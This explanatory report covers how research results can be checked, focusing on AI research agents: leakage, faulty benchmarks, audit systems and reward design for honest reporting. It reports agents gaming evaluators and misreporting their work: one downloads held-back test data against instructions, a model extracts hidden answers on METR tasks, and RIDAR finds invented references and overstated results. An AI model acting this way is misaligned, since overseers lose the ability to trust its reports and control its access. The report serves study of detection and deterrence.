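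The simplest remedy is to report the number of runs and their spread, as in "85.7% on average over 20 seeds (standard deviation 0.8, best 87.2%)." Readers can then make their own correction. If they know the author tried 20 changes, they can also demand stronger evidence for each, for example by dividing the 5% limit by 20. With a limit of 0.25% per test, the chance of any false positive in 20 independent tests falls from 64% to 4.9%. These corrections depend on an honest count, which should include versions of the classifier that the author abandoned.

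An author can also fix the selection rule before the first run. She might commit to reporting the average of seeds 1 to 20, or to testing only the run with the best validation accuracy. For an agent, the software can enforce the second rule by withholding test results until the agent has chosen a run. This would remove the influence that Luo and colleagues measured, provided the agent couldn't get the test labels some other way.

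### Runs and choices that leave no entry

None of these remedies covers runs on an unmonitored computer. The author could run all 20 seeds on a laptop in three hours and 20 minutes, find that seed 17 does best, then register a plan for a single run with seed 17 and submit it to the cluster. If the two machines give the same result, the register is complete, the bill matches, the plan predates the cluster run, and the paper truthfully reports the only registered run.

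A checker can expose this trick by rerunning the experiment with new seeds, even without finding the laptop. The average of five new runs would usually fall between 85.0% and 86.4%, well short of 87.2%. New seeds help less if the author used the laptop to try 20 designs on the same 250 test items, because the winning design may suit those particular items and keep doing well on them with any seed. To detect that, the checker needs test items that the author has never had.

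Agents make other choices before they run any experiments. Luo and colleagues gave the agents a list of 20 datasets, with meaningless names and five levels of difficulty, and asked them to pick four. The AI Scientist-v2 made its picks while writing up its idea. When the list included the best known score on each dataset, 47.1% of its picks came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when the list left the scores out. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The researchers had shuffled the list, so this habit didn't favor easy datasets, but a dataset's position on the list isn't a scientific reason to choose it.

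The choice of metric showed a similar pattern. The team supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the test data so that one would come out lower. Agent Laboratory chose its metric while planning. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed a particular measure first, it reported only that one, even in the ten where the other looked better. The AI Scientist-v2 used something other than the two supplied measures in 16 of its 40 runs. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a reader of the finished paper couldn't tell an arbitrary choice from a calculated one. An agent's planning messages may at least record the choice, if the software saves them, whereas a person who picks a dataset on a hunch leaves no such record.

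Selection can also happen without anyone choosing among results. Suppose 20 research groups each test the same useless idea once, on their own data, and each keeps a complete register of its runs. There is a 64% chance that at least one group gets a significant result at the 5% level, and that group is the most likely to publish.

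## What if the run is real and fully reported but the evaluation is wrong?

Suppose the researcher whose paper includes R17 solves the selection problem. She chooses a seed in advance, runs the script once and reports that the classifier labeled 218 of 250 test reviews correctly, an accuracy of 87.2%. The code matches the method section, and the log is intact. But 75 of the test reviews were also in the training data. The classifier got all 75 right, and 143 of the other 175, so its accuracy on reviews it hadn't seen before is 143 / 175 = 81.7%.

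Rerunning the script gives 218 again. New seeds give similar scores, because the classifier memorizes the 75 reviews whichever seed it starts from. Yet the paper's conclusion may be wrong. The older method scored 83.2% on all 250 reviews. If it works from a fixed list of words and never trained on any reviews, it had no such help, and the new classifier's apparent lead disappears. (A fair comparison would score both methods on the same 175 reviews.)

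Once somebody has identified the 75 shared reviews, the errors are strong evidence of memorization. The classifier made 32 mistakes, all on the other reviews. If it were equally accurate on both groups, the chance of this happening would be about four in a million.

### How test answers leak into training

Shared test items are only one kind of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the term for any false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types, which could all affect the review classifier:

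| Type of leakage | In the example | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | the author tests on the training reviews | the two files have the same hash |
| Duplicates | 75 reviews are in both sets | hash each review and look for matches |
| Preparing all the data together | she fills in missing star ratings using averages from both sets | the log shows that this step read the test set |
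| Choosing inputs on all the data | she keeps the 500 words that best separate good from bad reviews in both sets | the log shows that this step read the test set |
| Illegitimate inputs | the classifier knows whether the customer later asked for a refund | someone who knows the business asks when that information becomes available |
| Wrong time order | it trains on reviews from 2026 and "predicts" those from 2024 | compare the dates |
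| Related items | the same customers wrote reviews in both sets | compare customer numbers, if the data include them |
| Unrepresentative test set | she leaves out three-star reviews, which are the hardest to classify | compare the test set with the reviews the paper makes claims about |

Provenance records help most with the first four. Hashing whole files won't find the 75 shared reviews, because the files differ in other ways. Hashing each review separately misses a copy with an extra comma, so a thorough check also compares the wording. To detect the two kinds of faulty preparation, a program can search the provenance graph for any path from the test set to the trained classifier. An access log can show that a script opened the test file before the final evaluation, but not what it did with the contents.

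The same search can expose tuning on the test set, where an author tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score. But if she reads the scores on screen and types in the new settings by hand, the graph may have no arrow for that decision.

Illegitimate inputs need to be checked by someone who knows the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that used blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure. The files and timestamps could all be in order, and it would still take someone with medical knowledge to point out that patients take those drugs because they have already been diagnosed.

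The two researchers collected reviews of machine-learning research in 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers. A later version of their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it doesn't show how common leakage is in science overall. It also misses cases because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code.

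### The civil-war predictions

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested whether leakage had changed the conclusions of research on predicting civil wars. Researchers in this field use data such as a country's GDP and poverty rate to predict whether a war will begin. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

Kapoor and Narayanan's search produced 124 papers. Twelve of them focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the twelve, the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others had misused a dataset in which the gaps were already filled, and the fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

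A program that fills gaps in a table estimates each missing value from the rest of the table. If the table includes the column that records whether a war began, the estimates in the test data can contain information about the answer.

After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with a war above one without.) Leakage had helped the simple models too, but complex models pick up false patterns more easily, so comparing two methods on the same leaky data doesn't cancel out the error.

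According to the Princeton University page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. They were discoverable because the authors were willing to share their code and data. Another weakness, besides leakage, was that nine of the 12 papers compared models without giving a significance test or measure of uncertainty. One model had an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war, and its 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

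Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about possible leakage. Honest answers would have exposed the problem in all four papers, but readers need access to the code and data to check the answers.

### An agent that downloaded the test data

Research agents with internet access can also look up the answers. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a case involving their own system in *DiscoveryAgent*. The system had to predict how swapping one of a protein's building blocks for another changes what the protein does. The team gave it 555,501 measured changes from ProteinGym, and held back another 140,810 for the final test. ProteinGym is a public benchmark, so the held-back data were also online, and the agent downloaded test data despite an instruction not to.

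An audit agent, a second AI system that searches the project's records, noticed that DiscoveryAgent was using some stored predictions. It traced them back to the download and identified the research round in which the download happened.

The records also limited the damage. DiscoveryAgent saves its full state after every query and labels each code version with the round and query number. The team restored the state from the end of Round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the file system and resumed at Round 6. The final model ranked third among 113 methods. Without the saved state, the team would have had to start again or guess which later findings depended on the download.

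Later audits found no further contact with the test data, but they could only detect contact that left a trace in the project. If the underlying language model had been trained on ProteinGym data, DiscoveryAgent's records wouldn't show it.

Queen and colleagues excluded a rival agent, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. They also found a milder overlap in one of their own studies, on estimating the distances of galaxies. About 26.7% of the galaxies in the final test had been in the data DiscoveryAgent used while designing its models. The team had retrained the final models on separate data, so the models hadn't seen those galaxies, but the agent might have chosen designs that happened to suit them. The ranking didn't change when the team removed the shared galaxies and rescored the models.

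### When correct answers fail and wrong ones pass

Even without leakage, an evaluation can be wrong because the evaluator may have bugs. If R17's evaluator compares text exactly, it may reject "Positive" because the label file has "positive." If it searches for the label anywhere in the output, it will accept "not positive" as "positive." Running the evaluator on predictions with a known score, such as the correct labels or a file of blanks, exposes some of these bugs.

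A bug-free evaluator can still use the wrong metric. If 218 of the 250 test reviews were positive, a program that labeled every review positive would score 87.2% without reading any of them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite accuracy on such lopsided data as an example of a badly chosen metric. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive reviews with the accuracy on negative reviews, would give this program 50%.

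Two prominent tests of AI programming ability had widespread evaluator faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and must change the code, and hidden tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts check each problem in a larger set and removing the faulty ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which still found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined. These were problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed to solve, and at least six engineers examined each one. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs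 but the description covered only one.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recite problems or solutions from the benchmark, presumably because the original projects were in their training data. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and fix when given only its ID. Such memory is especially useful when passing a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced a required but unstated parameter.

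OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. The results are in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the benchmark | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Problems examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
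| Problems judged faulty | about 82 | 200 by AI agents with a researcher's final judgment, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | at least 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro rejected correct solutions, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

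The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the top model passed 587 of the 731 problems. If 249 problems are faulty, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 faulty ones, or at least 56 if the lower count of faulty problems is right. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved code histories.

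### One set of runs, three results

A score also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published measurements of the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

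GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out about the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon changed enormously depending on how METR scored those attempts:

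| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

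All three figures came from the same runs, so even a complete log can't show which is right. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a claim about solving tasks as intended, but that figure still depends on how well METR detects cheating. Any cheating it missed counts as a success and raises the 11.3-hour figure.

Fixing the scoring rule before the results are known helps here, as it does when choosing among runs. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) does this for software that predicts which research topics will grow. It fixes the predictions and the rule for judging them, then seals both with a date.

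### Could the agent have got there without the research?

Even a correct score may not be evidence of a discovery. An agent might run dozens of experiments and report a good program that the same language model could have written from public material without running any. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a test for this, the Discovery Certification Protocol. It has three stages, which they call gates:

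1. The agent's output must beat a baseline by a preset margin on data that the agent couldn't see.
2. Fresh agents try to match the score. They get the same model, tools, budget and starting information, plus every web page the original agent read, but not its history or any new measurements. If even one succeeds, by whatever method, the claim fails.
3. An optional experiment restarts the research from a saved point. Some agents get true results from their experiments and others get neutral messages, to measure how much the results helped.

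If all *n* fresh agents fail, the second gate gives an upper limit on the chance that another one would succeed:

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

Here α is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With 96 agents and a risk of 1%, the limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 0.047, just under the 5% that the protocol's trials allowed. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. The limit also doesn't rule out rare successes. If the true chance of success were 1%, all 96 agents would still fail 38% of the time.

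Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on two real datasets, one on yacht hulls and one on radar signals. For each, an agent had to fill in a table showing how well 16 versions of a prediction program work. It knew two of the values, measured eight and predicted the remaining six. None of the 96 fresh agents matched its score on either dataset.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the fresh agents had to predict 14 values from two, while the evaluator copied the eight measured values straight into the original agent's table. New agents that were allowed to take measurements reached the original score in only 9 of 30 attempts on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data, so the original runs may have been somewhat lucky. The third gate was inconclusive for both datasets. The team also collected and checked its own records, so it issued no formal certificates, which require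 an independent authority.

The second gate should catch an agent that finds the answers online, since the fresh agents get the same web pages and can copy the answers too. It can't catch a faulty evaluator, because the same evaluator scores all the agents.

### Withdrawing the right results

When someone finds a fault in an evaluation, provenance records can show which results it affects. For example, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would use SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard of AI progress. If a dashboard links each score to the benchmark version and to the model's result on each problem, its owners can remove the faulty problems and recalculate the scores without retesting any model.

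R17 would be just as easy to correct if the author had saved its predictions, because a program could drop the 75 shared reviews and print 81.7%. Other faults take more work to correct, such as filling in missing ratings using both sets, which would require her to prepare the data again and retrain the classifier.

The records help much less in noticing that something is wrong. *XScientist* (2026), which describes a system for keeping research agents' records, found that its checks could detect altered or inconsistent files but did not settle whether the results were scientifically valid. For R17, the most convincing test would use new reviews that someone else collects and labels after the author has finished the classifier. That person has to know the subject well enough to choose reviews like those the classifier will be used on, and to write labels that other experts would accept.

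## Do auditors with the full record catch more, and do agents then report more honestly?

A complete record helps only if someone reads it, and a research agent can produce tens of thousands of lines of code for one short paper. Several teams have therefore used a second AI system, the auditor, to read the record. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's auditor caught more faults when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper, and FabScore found hundreds of fabricated claims that a conference's AI reviewers had let through. Researchers have since tested how the layout of the record affects an auditor, and whether agents correct their reports when an auditor objects.

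### Fifty claims, half of them altered

Queen and colleagues ran such a test on DiscoveryAgent, their system that had once downloaded its own test data. In another project, it had built a program that sorts variable stars, whose brightness changes over time, into seven types. The team took 50 claims from that project's final report and had Claude models alter 25 of them to make the work look better. Some changes raised a number or a sample size, while others deleted a caveat or described a validation step that never took place. The team did this five times, with a different 25 each time, and had models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family label every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

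The auditor's score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really were false) with recall (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged). For example, an auditor that flags 24 of 25 false claims and wrongly flags one true claim scores 0.96. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the report and DiscoveryAgent's record, but 0.268 with the report alone.

The lower figure implies that the auditor with only the report flagged few claims, unless it did worse than guessing. Half of the 50 claims were false, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.667, and flagging nine at random would have scored about 0.26. "Uncertain" counted as a miss, although it is a sensible answer from an auditor with no evidence.

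The team repeated the test on two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent that received repeated prompts to continue. Auditors with those records did worse than auditors with DiscoveryAgent's, even when the evidence was there:

| What the altered report claimed | Where the true information was | Auditors who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos: data in one color band covered 58.7% of the stars, not 44.3% | in a separate output that the dataset summary only pointed to | 3 of 6 |
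| Kosmos: the program confused two rare star types 34% of the time, not 43% | inside a notebook's output, not in the main results table | 5 of 9 |
| Coding agent: inflated scores for rare star types | in summaries that mixed results from several versions of the model | 7 of 9 |
| Coding agent: no warning that the same data had served to choose the model and to evaluate it | spread across separate experiments | 0 of 3 |

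DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints store each question with a readable account of its result, so an auditor can trace a claim to the query and code behind it without searching the whole project. The other two records were a set of 50 notebook packages and one large working folder with chronological logs.

Queen and colleagues designed both the record and the test, so an independent repeat would be valuable. To check whether DiscoveryAgent's altered claims were easier to spot, they had AI graders rate the difficulty of each alteration without knowing which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead among claims of similar difficulty. Every altered claim contradicted the record by design, so a high score doesn't mean the science is right, and a claim that agrees with a mistaken analysis would count as supported.

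Auditors found some mistakes that nobody had planted. In a genetics project, an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had identified related genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. This undermined the conclusion of that round of research.

### Eight reviewers with one hour each

The same team tested whether an audit agent helps human reviewers. They generated a paper from an earlier stage of DiscoveryAgent's protein project and inserted 36 errors, leaving out any that were too obvious or almost impossible to find in the time allowed. Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper. Four worked from the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, which could read and search the record but couldn't change it.

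| Average per person | Paper and code | Record and audit agent added |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without the audit agent together found one inserted error. It's unclear how much of this large difference came from the record, because the team also barred that group from all AI tools, including ordinary chatbots and coding assistants. A third group with an AI assistant but no checkpoints would have helped to separate the effect of the record from that of AI assistance. Each group also had only four people, so one unusually good reviewer could have shifted an average considerably, and Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

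Even with help, a reviewer found fewer than one in ten of the inserted errors. Of the 33 problems that the assisted group reported, 19 matched no inserted error. Some of these may have been real faults in the paper and others false alarms. In one session, a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted the audit agent's objection, and the agent withdrew it.

### RIDAR: an audit of 300 runs

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, looked for violations that agents committed on their own. Their system works from a list of 14 types:

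| Stage | Types of violation |
|---|---|
| Idea | presenting known ideas as new; claiming novelty without a proper search |
| Literature | inventing references or their details; citing a real source for something it doesn't support |
| Experiment | breaking a stated limit; inventing results; leaving out bad results; designing a test that favors the conclusion; changing the design to suit the results; letting test data shape the method; exploiting the evaluator; altering the evaluator |
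| Writing | misdescribing real work; overstating a result or hiding an important limitation |

Two AI systems do the audit. The Analyzer reads the agent's record in segments, notes the goals, limits and results, and answers 22 questions about each segment. One question is whether every number in a claim is the quantity named in its label, from the same metric, data and run. The Analyzer then proposes violations and cites the lines that show them. The Verifier checks each proposal and reads the whole record for anything the Analyzer missed. A finding enters the report only if both agree. Ordinary software checks that the Analyzer has covered every segment and that the cited lines exist.

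Seventeen experts annotated 60 runs, which averaged almost 800 steps each. RIDAR had a precision of 87.1%, a recall of 83.3% and an F1 of 85.2% against their annotations. Without the violations added by the Verifier's second reading, recall would have been 38.9% and precision 93.2%. F1 drops to 72.5% if RIDAR also has to name the same type of violation as the expert, so its counts for individual types are less reliable than its totals.

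The team then applied RIDAR to 300 runs in which six combinations of models and software worked on 50 tasks. RIDAR reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the runs. Misdescribed work and overstated results made up 57.6% of the violations. In one run, an agent combined several image classifiers and tested how stable its choice was by repeating the selection on 40 random resamples of the data. The agent reported that the chosen core of classifiers appeared in more than 90% of the resamples. One classifier appeared in 38 of the 40, but two others appeared in only 25 and 22. The agent had also added a fourth classifier later and never included it in the analysis.

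A run could contain hundreds of steps, and one exaggerated sentence was enough for it to count, so the 299 runs don't mean that nearly every agent project is fraudulent. RIDAR also counted failed attempts to cheat, unless the agent stopped because it recognized the problem. If RIDAR was as precise here as on the annotated runs, the experts wouldn't have confirmed about 500 of its 3,964 findings.

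Siow and colleagues also deliberately left the agents able to break some rules. In the machine-learning competitions, the agents could open a folder containing the test answers but were told not to use them to develop their methods. The instructions set a 24-hour limit, but a run could continue for 48 hours and use an extra processor. In 88% of the runs on these competitions, the agent let test data shape its method or exploited the evaluator. That figure applies to agents whose rules are not technically enforced. Blocking access to the folder would have prevented some of these violations, but not the false sentence about the 40 resamples.

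### Feedback while the agent is working

A second version of RIDAR follows a run as it happens and sends objections to the agent. When the agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open until the Analyzer has reviewed the final documents and the agent has had a chance to correct them, within limits on time and the number of rounds.

The team repeated 60 of the runs with this feedback. The average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4, a 36.8% drop. The total fell by 328, and invented references, misused references and misdescribed work accounted for 198 of that drop. An agent can fix many of these by editing its text, so the agents reported more accurately when they were audited during the run. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same model served as Analyzer during the run and in the final count. If that model overlooks some kind of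 violation, both steps will miss it unless the Verifier catches it.

To explain why violations persisted, Siow and colleagues examined the eight pairs of runs in which the version with feedback ended up with more violations. These runs had 67 violations left:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The live auditor didn't detect the violation | 85.1% |
| It did, but time ran out before the feedback reached the agent | 10.4% |
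| The agent received the feedback but didn't fully repair the problem | 4.5% |

The live version has no Verifier and no access to later evidence. For example, a claim in a plan may become false only when the agent drops an experiment 300 steps later. In these runs, agents rarely ignored or rejected the feedback they received. The team chose the eight pairs where the method had done worst, so the other 52 may have had a different mix of reasons.

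### How large must a penalty be?

Feedback corrects one report but doesn't change the model, so the report from the next unaudited run may contain the same kinds of false claims. A developer or journal could instead attach consequences to the audit's outcome, either for the agent or for the person using it.

Suppose that R17 scored 83.6%, and that reporting 87.2% would bring an extra gain *G*, such as a higher chance of acceptance. An auditor examines a random share *a* of all reports and detects a share *d* of the false ones it examines. A false report then gets caught with probability *q* = *a* × *d*. If being caught cancels the gain and adds a penalty *F*, the average return from the false report is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*. Honesty pays better when

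*F* > *G* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

With a 20% audit rate and 85% detection, *q* is 0.17, and the penalty must exceed 0.83 / 0.17 ≈ 4.9 times the gain. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed 1 / 0.17 ≈ 5.9 times the gain.

| Share of reports audited | Minimum penalty at 85% detection | Minimum penalty at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 × gain | 19 × gain |
| 20% | 4.9 × gain | 9 × gain |
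| 50% | 1.4 × gain | 3 × gain |
| 100% | 0.2 × gain | 1 × gain |

The penalty could be a retraction or the loss of a grant for a person, while for a model the developer can subtract from its reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes well-rewarded answers more common. If false reports receive more reward on average than honest ones, training will tend to produce more of them, even if the model doesn't reason about the risk.

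### Training models on honest answers

Few published training experiments directly reward honest or verified reporting. The closest use small models or programming exercises, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents that write papers.

*hacktrace* (2026) penalizes a model during training when detectors find signs of cheating as it writes code. Under ordinary training, an AI judge found cheating in 82–91% of the programs that passed the visible tests. With a penalty weight of 1, cheating still accounted for 30–39% of passes after 120 training steps, because a detected shortcut could receive a higher reward than an honest failure. With a weight of 10, cheating fell below 1%. This fits the calculation above for an agent that keeps its gain, where the penalty must exceed the gain unless the detector is perfect.

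Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward that can verify one answer but not the other. A model reads a short program and has two options. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which earns a reward *r* if a checker confirms the failure. Or it can answer "correct," which earns a smaller reward *b* without a check, since tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's failing inputs work with probability *p*, the honest answer earns *pr* on average, so honesty should survive when

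*pr* / *b* > 1

One of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a verified answer had to be at least 1 / 0.735 ≈ 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Across seven combinations of models and tasks, no run above this threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. In runs below it, honesty collapsed unless training improved the model's verified answers quickly enough to raise *pr* / *b* above 1.

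The simple rule ignores programs that really are correct. Training on those also makes the answer "correct" more common, and this adds a term κ:

*p̃r* / *b* > 1 + κ

Here *p̃* is the model's current success rate, weighted toward the programs where it still gives both answers. κ is large at first and shrinks as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs. Runs just above the threshold therefore became less honest before they recovered, and a developer who stopped early might have concluded that the reward had failed.

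Raising the reward for the honest answer eventually backfired. When *pr* / *b* was 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An auditor trained with such a reward would accuse many honest authors. Bottman and Oblomkov had better results on a logic task when they started with a high reward and cut it later. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest at the final reward. When the same model was trained at that reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%.

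Many statements in research reports are like the unchecked "correct." A reader can check R17's score of 0.836 against the log, but not the statement "we found no leakage." If a developer rewards both statements and can check only the score, the model may learn to say it found no leakage whether or not it looked for any.

Honest reporting can also change if training doesn't reward it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes training that rewards only the outcome of a task, not admitting failure. Models that shared the same training up to a midpoint could still later differ in how they reported their failures.

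An agent penalized only for false statements can avoid the penalty by reporting less. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends scoring the task and the report separately, and testing with an unfaithful, a faithful and an overcautious version of each report. In one of its cases, a coding agent claimed to have added a tooltip (a small pop-up explanation) in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had only imported the necessary code. A faithful report would list six tooltips and the unfinished seventh. An overcautious one might say only that some tooltips may be missing. All three versions should get the same credit for the task, and the faithful one should get the most credit for reporting.

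A reward based on how a report reads carries a similar risk. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that a score based on surface features would be higher for the model that invented more references, though the study's design can't show that such a reward caused the inventions. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide violations instead of avoiding them. Even without training, agents told to evade review in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adapted to the review's feedback, and some exploits went undetected.

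### Who checks the auditor?

Even an auditor far more accurate than the one in Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's study would raise many false alarms if most claims were true. If the auditor's precision and recall in the DiscoveryAgent test were both 0.965, it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the true claims. In a set of 1,000 claims with 50 false ones, it would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 33, so about four in ten of its flags would be wrong.

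Those mistakes do more harm when findings lead to penalties. If the auditor flags 10% of the honest reports it examines, the minimum penalty in the earlier example rises from 4.9 to 5.5 times the gain, because honest agents are now sometimes penalized too. On average, an honest agent would lose about 11% of what a dishonest one stands to gain. That is a reason to have a person confirm each finding before anyone acts on it. Siow and colleagues consider human review necessary when the stakes are high. But if each finding takes ten minutes to check, reviewing a run with RIDAR's average of 13.2 findings takes more than two hours.

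The amount of computation needed for the automatic part varies widely. The detector in *hacktrace* added about 0.1 seconds to a training step of roughly 107 seconds. RIDAR needs two large models to read a record that may contain hundreds of steps, so a journal might audit only a sample, and the penalty would have to rise to make up for the lower chance of being audited.

A second auditor helps less if it misses the same false claims as the first. Two auditors that each miss 15% of false claims would together miss about 2% if their errors were independent, but 15% if they missed the same ones. RIDAR's Analyzer and Verifier are models from different developers. Siow and colleagues chose them that way because models tend to favor their own output, and it may also make the two less likely to miss the same claims. However, the Analyzer was GLM-5.3, and an earlier model in the same family, GLM-5.2,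 had produced 50 of the 60 runs in the accuracy test, so RIDAR may do better or worse on other models' work.

Blind spots also weaken the deterrence calculation, which assumes that every false report has the same 85% chance of being caught. If the auditor always catches some kinds of false claim and never catches others, no penalty will discourage the kinds it misses. Training could even make those kinds more common by removing the ones it catches.

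An auditor needs an incentive to do the work. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a model to decide whether programs are acceptable. Of the training programs, 85% were unacceptable, so the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them. In a trial run with that reward, the model's training score rose while its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The developers then gave little reward for a correct rejection unless the model supplied an input that made the program fail when run. An auditor of research reports could likewise get little reward for a correct rejection unless it cites the log line that contradicts the report.

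A journal could also test its auditor by mixing altered claims into real reports, as Queen and colleagues did, and counting how many the auditor catches. The journal would need new alterations regularly, because a developer could train a model to recognize the old ones. The rewards used to train the research agent are harder for outsiders to inspect. According to Ding and colleagues, developers often release such an agent's model and training data without a version of the reward function that others can run, so outsiders can't check whether it rewarded work the agent had really done.
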